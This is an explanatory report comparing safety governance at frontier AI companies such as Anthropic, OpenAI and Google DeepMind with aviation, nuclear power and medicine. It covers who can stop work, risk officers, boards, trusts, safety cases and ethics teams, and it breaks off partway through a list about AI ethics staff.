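# How AI companies organise safety, compared with aviation, nuclear power and medicine

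## The four industries and what is compared

Safety governance is the set of roles, rules and checks that determine who in an organisation may accept a risk, who may stop work, and who verifies that people did both properly. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, the law sets much of this governance, and government inspectors check that organisations comply. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), designed most of their safety governance themselves and can change it.

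For example, American airlines must write down which levels of management may accept a safety risk. A dispatcher whose post is not listed cannot accept one, even if the flight is late.

### Basic concepts

A hazard is something that could do harm. A risk is a judgement of how severe and how likely that harm would be. Ice on a wing is a hazard, and its risk depends on how likely it is to bring the aircraft down and how many people are aboard. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the US government's online text of its aviation safety rules, defines the terms similarly. The same distinction applies to AI. Anthropic's Mythos system can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by a nonprofit. That ability is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who can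 use the model and what safeguards restrict them.

Companies also use "risk" in a wider sense, which can cause confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm to people. Losing a lawsuit would therefore be a risk only under ISO 31000. When a company says that a board committee "oversees risk", it could mean risk to the company's objectives, risk of harm to people, or both.

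A safety management system is a documented, organisation-wide routine for finding hazards, judging and reducing risks, checking that the measures work, and training staff. Under American rules, an airline that rewrites its de-icing procedure has to look for hazards in the new version, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before anyone uses it, monitor the results, and train the crews. These steps are simple, and they are valuable because staff follow them even when nobody is particularly worried.

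The three lines divide duties among operating staff, who own the risks, a separate risk function, which challenges them, and internal audit, which checks both. In an AI company, a research lead might judge a new model safe, the risk team might dispute the testing, and the auditors would check whether the risk team saw the full results. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) separates the last two roles well. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit tells the board how much to trust that report.

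The origins of the three lines model are obscure, but bank regulators made it popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for internal auditors, maintains the standard version. Its 2020 text allowed companies to combine the work of operating staff and risk staff. The IIA conceded in that text that risk staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, whereas audit has to be. In July 2026 the IIA issued a new version as one of its *Statements of Position*, which kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

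Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although three quarters of respondents to a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisations used it. One criticism he collected, which applies directly to AI, is that a risk team may not realise it sees only what the operating staff choose to show it.

Defence in depth means putting several independent barriers between a hazard and the public, so that safety never depends on just one. A reactor has sealed fuel rods, shielding, backup cooling and a containment building. In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traced the phrase to the trench systems of the First World War and its use for civilian reactors to a 1965 letter to Congress. The NRC's glossary entry, *Defense in depth*, includes the word "independent" in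 its definition, and independence is the hardest part to achieve. An AI company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter that blocks them, but if the same trick of phrasing gets past both, the company has only one barrier.

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with schedule or cost. In a good safety culture, a technician reports a worn valve the day before a restart, knowing that the repair will take a week, and her manager thanks her. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists nine traits of such a culture, including a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Safety culture is hard to legislate for, and even in nuclear power some of what keeps people safe is up to the operator. The NRC tells operators that the statement "is not a regulation"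 and leaves them to work out how to apply it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An engine maker might argue that its engine will survive a bird strike, citing the blade design and tests in which the engine kept running. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes an argument for why the results are enough.

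Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include them in their safety frameworks, the published documents in which a company says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI companies have adopted the method as well as the name. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI companies mostly argue, once the model exists, that testers failed to find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody would accept this for an aircraft, because its safety comes from decisions made throughout development and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. They call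 a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", a term safety engineers already used about their own industries. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even when engineers do them properly, though most practitioners believe they do, and roughly the same is true of the three lines of defence.

### The organisations

Airlines and aircraft makers represent aviation. The American rule on safety management systems dates from 2015, and a 2024 revision extended it to companies that hold approval for both the design and manufacture of an aircraft. Existing makers have until 28 May 2027 to comply, so for some of them a legally required safety management system is nearly as new as the safety arrangements at AI companies.

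Reactor operators represent nuclear power in this comparison. They have primary responsibility for safety, and regulatory oversight does not relieve them of it. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain, which has legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites.

In medicine, hospitals, drug makers and device makers differ enough that treating them as one kind of organisation would mislead. Hospitals treat one patient at a time and rely heavily on their staff's judgement. Drug makers sell a fixed product and must first satisfy a regulator with trial evidence. Device makers sell engineered products and have their own international standard for risk management, ISO 14971. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers drugs and devices, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission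 critical* (2023) describes, while hospitals answer to other bodies.

The older industries are not equally good at organising safety. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which David Bates of Harvard cited a study that found one in four hospital inpatients suffered harm. He blamed part of the problem on systems that rely on staff to report it. Mark Peters of Battelle, which works with nuclear and biological hazards, described safety there as part of the culture. The contrast is only suggestive, because it rests on two speakers, each talking about his own field. It still suggests that anyone using medicine as a model needs to specify which part of medicine they mean.

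The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that no regulated industry is a perfect analogue for AI. But a frontier AI company shares features with several of them. It releases a product, as a drug maker does, and then operates it around the clock for the public, as an airline does.

### Inside a frontier AI company

AI companies name and divide their safety staff in different ways, but the work falls into roughly six functions. The examples in the table come from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

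| Function | What its staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety research | Study how to make advanced models do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do | Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams |
| Capability testing | Measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | OpenAI's Preparedness team |
| Responsible AI or ethics | Judge fairness, privacy and effects on society | (outside the survey's question) |
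| Abuse prevention | Detect and block harmful use of products already on sale | Anthropic's Safeguards team |
| Information security | Protect the models and the company's systems from theft and attack | Meta's AI Security Team |
| Policy | Deal with governments and draft the company's public commitments | (outside the survey's question) |

The two gaps exist because the survey covered technical safety staff. Ethics and policy teams are harder to see from outside, and no comparable source has figures for them.

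The functions have different origins. Safety research is old by the standards of the field, and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it began as a safety research lab. Responsible-AI teams grew largely out of research on bias and fairness. Abuse prevention follows the pattern of the teams that police social media platforms, and any large technology company has security and policy departments. Capability testing took its present shape later, when companies began to publish safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write such frameworks, which gave the testers the more formal job of establishing whether a model had reached a level at which the company had promised to act.

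Because the functions accumulated in this way, they do not match the three lines exactly. A team that builds a safeguard does the work of operating staff, and if it then evaluates the safeguard, it also does the work of the risk function. In its survey answer, OpenAI places research on controlling models and tests for dangerous capabilities in the same group of safety teams. The IIA's model permits combining these roles, provided that independent auditors check the work. When Schuett looked in 2022, neither the large technology companies nor the smaller AI labs seemed to have adopted the three lines, though the large companies did have internal audit departments.

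European rules now encourage something close to the three lines overseen by a board. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance on the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

### What the evidence can bear

Public federal regulations set out what an American airline must do, and the regulator can demand data showing whether the airline has a working system. The NRC inspects reactor operators, and it rewrote part of its inspection programme to look for weak safety culture after a reactor vessel head deteriorated at the Davis-Besse plant. That episode also shows that operators can fail to meet public rules.

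AI companies have few public duties, and those are recent. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, some of which are in force and others soon will be. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own documents, from ratings, from leaks to journalists and from incident reports.

The *AI Safety Index*, the fullest of the ratings, covers nine companies on 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine answered its survey. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot verify their claims, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. The index also has trouble distinguishing companies with poor practices from those that disclose little. For example, its summary on xAI reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI had not returned the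 survey. The lack of evidence is a bad sign, though it doesn't prove that xAI has no such team.

Companies' answers to the survey need to be interpreted as carefully as their failures to respond. When asked how far they had put their safety frameworks into effect, Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta answered "substantially", and OpenAI said the work was in progress. Those answers might reflect real differences, or OpenAI may just have read the question more strictly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published framework, claimed to have all five emergency measures listed in the survey, including a live drill within the past year and a named incident commander on a round-the-clock roster. The index lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths, although the institute had no independent way to confirm the company's claims.

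The evidence collected in the index is more useful than the ranking. The grades are the averaged opinions of up to seven reviewers, who weighted the indicators as they saw fit. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a policy position and does not show how the company runs its safety work.

Company documents also change quickly, so a description of a safety framework can be out of date within months. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

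A written rule does not show whether staff follow it. The best evidence of that comes from people the company does not control, such as inspectors, outside testers with real access, courts and sometimes former employees. This is also true of airlines and hospitals, but they have more such people examining them than AI companies do.

The comparison takes seven tasks in turn, then the reasons why the organisations differ and the arguments for and against copying the older industries. The tasks are:

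1. assigning responsibility for safety, including the power to stop work
2. deciding questions of ethics
3. finding hazards and settling how much risk is acceptable
4. deciding whether to go ahead
5. making safety part of everyday work
6. reporting failures and learning from them
7. checking the company, from inside and from outside

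## Who answers for safety and who can stop the work

Often one person answers for safety and another can stop the work. An airline's chief executive answers for every flight, but the captain decides whether a particular flight leaves in a thunderstorm. A safety director may have neither the final responsibility nor the power to stop anything, and has the job of telling the others about problems, even when they would rather not hear about them.

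### Airlines

American rules require every airline to name an accountable executive, who answers to the regulator for safety. Under the safety management rules in the eCFR, that person must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. A vice-president of safety who needs the finance department's approval to hire more inspectors would not qualify. The accountable executive signs the safety policy, reviews the airline's safety performance, and appoints managers who run the safety management system and report back regularly.

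The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide minimum standards for managing aviation safety in Annex 19 to its founding treaty. It calls for an accountable executive, and for a safety manager to run the safety management system day to day.

The nearest American post is the director of safety. According to the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (2026), an airline must fill this post full-time with someone qualified by training and experience. The same rule applies to the chief pilot and the director of maintenance. The airline must state the director's duties and authority in its manual. If the director leaves, it has 10 days to tell the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some airlines run with fewer posts, but only if the FAA agrees that this is safe.

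None of this gives the director of safety power to ground an aircraft. The director advises, and the accountable executive can disagree.

People much lower in an airline's hierarchy have the power to stop a flight. Federal rules give the captain final authority over operating the aircraft. A dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the captain for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. The airline can look for another captain, but that captain must also judge whether the flight can operate safely.

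### Reactor operators

A reactor operator may hire contractors to do safety work, and even to check it, but as the licence holder it remains responsible for both.

American nuclear rules are stricter about independence than the aviation rules. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's rules requires quality assurance staff, who verify that others did safety-related work correctly, to report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must also have the freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and check that someone carried them out.

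The NRC lets each company choose its own organisational structure. A quality manager can report to the head of the site or to head office, for example, but the NRC would probably object if she reported to the person responsible for finishing repairs on time. An operator needs the NRC's permission before it weakens its approved quality programme.

The operators in the control room hold personal licences from the NRC, and nobody else may work the reactor's controls unless they are training under a licensed operator's supervision. Plant procedures, which follow an industry standard, give the operator at the controls authority to shut the reactor down without consulting anyone first if he judges that it is in danger.

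In slower-moving cases, the licence often determines whether the reactor must shut down. It lists the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs, and how long the plant may run without it. If a backup pump is still broken when that time runs out, the plant must begin shutting down and tell the NRC within four hours of starting the shutdown. Nobody has to persuade the sales department, because the company and the regulator agreed on these limits years earlier, when they wrote the licence.

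### Hospitals and drug makers

Hospitals spread responsibility more widely. A federal rule, 42 CFR 482.21, applies to those that treat patients under Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme for older people. It makes the governing body, medical staff and administrators jointly accountable for running a quality and safety programme, setting clear expectations and providing enough resources. The rule does not require a single accountable executive, and it has no equivalent of Criterion I. A patient-safety director may well report to a chief operating officer who is also trying to open a new wing on schedule.

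Clinicians have strong powers to refuse or stop an individual patient's treatment. A surgeon can refuse to operate, and many hospitals let any member of the surgical team stop an operation before the first cut.

Drug makers are closer to the nuclear model. A company that sells medicines in the European Union must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, which means watching for harm from drugs already on sale. This person must live and work in the EU, and the company gives regulators their name and contact details. The company must also give the person enough authority to influence how it monitors for harm, but that authority does not extend to taking a drug off the market.

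A different qualified person does have a veto over individual batches of medicine. Under EU law, the company cannot sell a batch until this person certifies that the company made and tested it as the regulator approved. Whether a batch meets that requirement is a narrow enough question for one professional to answer and sign for.

Nearly all of the strongest powers to stop work in the older industries cover a single flight, reactor, operation or batch, and using them is a normal part of business. Frontier AI companies release a major model only a few times a year, and each release matters to the whole company. A tester who could veto a release would have more power than any captain, which may partly explain why no frontier company has given a tester that power.

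### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed arrangements. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), creates the post of responsible scaling officer, a staff member who implements the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches. The job resembles that of an airline's accountable executive, except that the officer oversees how others allocate the budget instead of controlling it, as the airline executive does.

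Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report on its models. Colleagues criticise the draft, and then the chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and a separate trust, which therefore normally learn of the decision after it has been made.

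As an exception, both the board and the trust have to approve the report if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rival models already pose similar risks. The extra check is sensible here because "the others are doing it" is the argument most likely to appeal to a company that is falling behind its rivals.

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duty to approve decisions suggests that either of them could block a release, but the officer is an employee of the company the chief executive runs.

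The policy also does not specify who appoints the responsible scaling officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. This put him in two of the three lines, because the chief science officer helps to direct the research and the responsible scaling officer judges its risks. A nuclear quality manager who also ran the maintenance schedule would struggle to show that she was independent of it. However, a co-founder is hard to pressure. An independent officer two levels below the chief executive might have a clearer reporting line but much less influence.

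The more unusual part of Anthropic's structure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its November flotation, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide written shortly before the flotation. The agreement governing the trust was not public.

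The trust cannot directly postpone a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They could replace directors, who could then instruct or replace the chief executive, but that would be slow if a launch were only days away. Policy changes that Anthropic (2026) made in April gave the trustees some quicker powers, letting them demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

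The trust can elect a majority of the board, but it has not always had one in practice. In early October, loops counted seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three trust-elected directors out of six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom those directors were supposed to oversee, had the power to break ties.

Since Anthropic went public, its seven co-founders have together held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

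The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan runs a company subject to drug-safety law. Anthropic also uses a stock-exchange exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Companies without that exemption need independent directors for this job.

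### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advising from deciding more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand the information needed to judge it.

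OpenAI's safety committee gained a stronger legal basis when the company restructured in October 2025. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI kept the committee under its nonprofit parent and gave it the power to halt a release, even one allowed under the company's own thresholds. This is the closest any frontier AI company comes to an outside guarantee of such a power, because OpenAI would have to answer to both attorneys general if it dropped the arrangement. The committee still depends on staff to tell it when something is wrong.

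Outsiders have found it hard to establish even which safety staff AI companies have. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its capability-testing team, the month before. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An airline could hardly have a similar dispute with the press about its director of safety, because the FAA would have the name on file.

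In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the advisory group, the board committee and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the company dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute. But if they are right about the fear, all three bodies are weaker, because a committee cannot halt a release over a problem nobody has told it about.

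### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other companies mostly leave the decision to executives. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council for the most advanced systems, that could approve its plan for a model with dangerous capabilities. The company also wrote that it aimed to tell governments if a model posed a serious, unresolved risk to the public.

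Meta's framework of the same month gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft's framework gave it to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. xAI's framework of August 2025 described "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks, but no separate body to challenge them.

A committee of executives lets people who disagree discuss the matter directly, and members who know the product well can ask better questions than a distant board. Its weakness is that the same executives are usually also responsible for revenue.

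| Post or body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's director of safety | The airline | The accountable executive | The FAA, within 10 days of a change or vacancy |
| Reactor's quality staff | The licence holder | Senior managers, within the limits of the licence | The NRC, before any weakening of the quality programme |
| Drug maker's pharmacovigilance person | The company | Senior managers, on whether to keep selling | EU regulators, who hold the person's name |
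| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | No published rule | Perhaps the chief executive; the board | The public, through risk reports |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Management | The chief executive, then the board | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Two attorneys general, who hold OpenAI to the terms |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Google's senior management | Governments, in serious cases and at the company's discretion |
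| Deciding executives at Meta and Microsoft | Management | The chief executive and board | Nobody in particular |
| xAI's risk owners | Management | Management | Possibly the police, if a serious threat is imminent |

Companies choose their own safety staff in every industry in the table. The older industries differ from AI most in the last column. In those industries, a regulator knows who holds the post, or what the quality programme contains, and the company cannot change either without the regulator knowing.

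### A study of twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how far such arrangements appear in the companies' published documents. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI risk management. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 judgements.

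The criteria covered finding, analysing and reducing risks, as well as governance, meaning who decides, who challenges and who checks. The median score was 20% for governance and 18% overall. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Most good governance practices therefore already appeared in at least one company's document, though no company had adopted them all. They suggest that governance scores higher because companies can borrow practices from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis for AI still have to be invented. That seems right, since any company can quickly appoint a risk officer, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will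 help someone build a weapon.

Few companies had an executive risk officer, and the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi-based G42 got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and noticed that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development.

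These scores cover only the companies' written frameworks. A zero for internal audit means that the framework gives auditors no part in managing these risks, not that the company has no auditors, since big listed companies do have them. A company could also earn points for a risk officer whom everyone ignores. The study records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and another team might have scored some of the vaguer passages differently. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, so its scores apply to an old version.

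The documents now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, so that they have less to violate. Criterion I avoids this problem by setting a minimum that every reactor operator must meet.

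### When the safety officer wants a delay

Suppose that a head of safety asks for a four-week delay and the head of the business refuses.

At an airline, the dispute might be about a new winter route to a mountain airport. The director of safety wants crews to practise the approach in a simulator first, but the commercial director has already sold tickets. Federal rules require a risk assessment of the new procedures, and only managers at the levels on the airline's list may accept the remaining risk. If the commercial director is not on that list, she cannot accept the risk of flying without the training, though the accountable executive can still side with her. The airline has to keep records of the assessment, and the FAA can demand information about the safety system. If the director of safety resigns in protest, the FAA will learn of the resignation within 10 days. The captain and the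 dispatcher can also each refuse to let the flight depart.

A quality manager at a reactor finds that a contractor cannot document its inspection of a weld in the backup cooling system. She asks to delay the restart, and a manager refuses. The delay could cost around a million dollars a day. She has a legal right to take the matter to that manager's superiors. If the missing inspection means that the cooling system does not count as working, the licence forbids the restart regardless of the refusal. If it is a matter of judgement, senior managers can overrule her, but NRC inspectors work at the plant and can ask to see the paperwork the same day.

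The rules on independence cover a plant's quality staff, but pressure over cost and schedule can also affect the regulator, as it did with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks in the reactor vessel head. The owner wanted to keep running until its planned refuelling in the spring, and they compromised on mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the head, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's own inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner expense.

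A hospital's patient-safety director might want more training for nurses before a robotic surgery unit opens. If the finance chief refuses, the chief executive decides. The governing body is responsible for the result, but no federal rule guarantees that it will hear about the disagreement beforehand. The surgeons could decline to use the robot, which might be the hospital's most effective safeguard.

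At a drug maker, the person responsible for pharmacovigilance might want to postpone a launch in three more countries after reports of liver damage. He cannot forbid the launch, but the company has to give regulators new information that could change the balance of the drug's benefits and risks. Regulators can then suspend the drug, even if the commercial director won the argument for launching it only days earlier.

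An AI company's testers might want four more weeks to find out how much a new model helps with cyberattacks, and the head of product might refuse because a rival released a similar model last week. At Anthropic, the head of product could not overrule the responsible scaling officer alone. The chief executive would decide, and if he sided with the head of product, the officer would have to rely on a duty to approve releases, which has not been tested in public. The board and the trust would receive the internal criticism along with the decision, probably too late to affect the launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive could reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the board's committee could then halt the release if it learned of the dispute in time. At Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the matter would stay among executives unless one of them took it to the board. None of these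 companies has an on-site inspector who can ask for the paperwork, as NRC inspectors can at a reactor.

AI companies sometimes agree to delay models over safety concerns. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Both companies accepted delays despite fierce competition, which counts in their favour. But the leadership agreed to the delay in both cases, so neither shows what happens to a safety officer when the leadership refuses.

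The best-known attempt to overrule a chief executive took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The dispute was not about delaying a particular model, and people still disagree about its causes. But it shows that even a board with formal authority may have to reverse its decision within a week if the staff side with the chief executive. If Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's filing correctly, founders and employees there could overrule the company's trust by voting, without a revolt.

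## Where ethics is decided

An ethics function is a team, committee or officer that judges whether an organisation's work is right or fair, as distinct from whether it is technically safe. For example, early tests might suggest that a new drug will injure two in every hundred people in its trial. To decide whether to run the trial, someone still has to weigh those injuries against what doctors could learn, and judge whether the volunteers understand what they are agreeing to.

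### Medicine

In the United States, anyone who wants to test a treatment on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects participants. The modern system followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

The main rule, 45 CFR 46, covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for. It requires a review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Members with a conflict of interest cannot take part in the review. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. A hospital's managers can block research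 that the board has approved, but they cannot approve research that it has refused. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies nearly the same rules to trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, according to eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*.

No AI company is known to have given an ethics team a veto like this. However, the boards' remit is narrow. Under both sets of rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board reviewing a trial of a chatbot therapist would ask whether the volunteers' private information was protected, but not how the product might affect friendship if millions of people later used it. An AI company that uses its own money to test two chatbot personalities on its customers generally doesn't need a board's approval.

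A hospital's clinical ethics committee deals with patient care. If a family wants to keep a dying man on a ventilator and his doctors think this only prolongs his suffering, either side can ask the committee for help. The American Medical Association tells these committees to act as advisers and educators, so nobody has to accept their recommendations, but doctors who reject one should explain why.

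About 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). A later national survey, described in Relias Media's *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap*, found that 97% had an ethics programme. Outside pressure probably explains much of the growth. Hoffman and Tarzian describe a 1987 Maryland law that required ethics committees, a similar licensing condition in New Jersey and, perhaps most important, a 1992 accreditation standard that required hospitals to have a way to resolve ethical dilemmas.

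A hospital with an ethics committee may rarely use it. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022) estimated that U.S. hospitals held 68,000 ethics consultations a year, nearly twice as many as in 2000, but the median hospital held only three. Small hospitals may have few hard cases, but they also reported in the national survey that staff sometimes didn't know the service existed. Useful questions for judging an ethics committee, in a hospital or an AI company, include how many cases it heard last year and what happened to its advice.

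### Airlines and reactors

Airlines and nuclear operators rarely have an ethics department in this sense. Many have ethics and compliance offices, but these mostly handle bribery, conflicts of interest and complaints about colleagues. They do not decide how much risk passengers or people living near a reactor should bear. Regulators have largely settled that, partly by setting numerical limits.

For example, American airlines let children under two fly on a parent's lap, although a separate seat with a restraint would be safer. In 2005 the FAA decided not to require the seats. It reasoned that some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and that more people would die on the roads than the seats would save in the air. The country's accident investigators disagreed, but the FAA had made the decision, so no airline needed an ethicist to work out the answer. The law also settles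 some questions of fairness, such as whether an airline may turn away a passenger because she uses a wheelchair.

When a regulator decides ethical questions, the public can comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect, and a scrupulous company doesn't lose customers to a less scrupulous one, because the rule binds both. But regulators are slow, and companies can come to treat the legal minimum as their whole duty.

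### People who do ethics work in AI

Few laws govern whether an AI company's chatbot may play a user's girlfriend, or which living artists' styles its image generator may imitate. People inside the company decide these questions, and from the late 2010s companies hired specialists to help them. Researchers have interviewed many of these specialists, but the interviews in the best-known studies took place before most of today's AI products existed.

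For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California and observed industry meetings. They called these people "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for a project. Ethics owners struggled to work out where in the company they belonged, since lawyers, policy staff and product designers all did similar work. Their colleagues tended to assume that talented engineers could solve ethical problems with tools such as checklists, and that any solution had to be commercially viable.

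Metcalf and colleagues feared that staff would get used to small lapses, as engineers at NASA had before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They also noticed that companies learned from each other's scandals but rarely from each other's good decisions, because companies seldom talk about products they chose not to launch.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, spoke to 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteers who did responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and more than half worked alone. Most described their organisations as reactive. One way to get a manager's attention was to ask what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. Participants in a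 workshop on the early findings recommended that people at several levels of a company be able to veto a project.

By the time of Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, more of the work was a paid job, but the people doing it still had little authority. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events. They found three main obstacles:

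- Product launches came first. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when any change would threaten the launch date.
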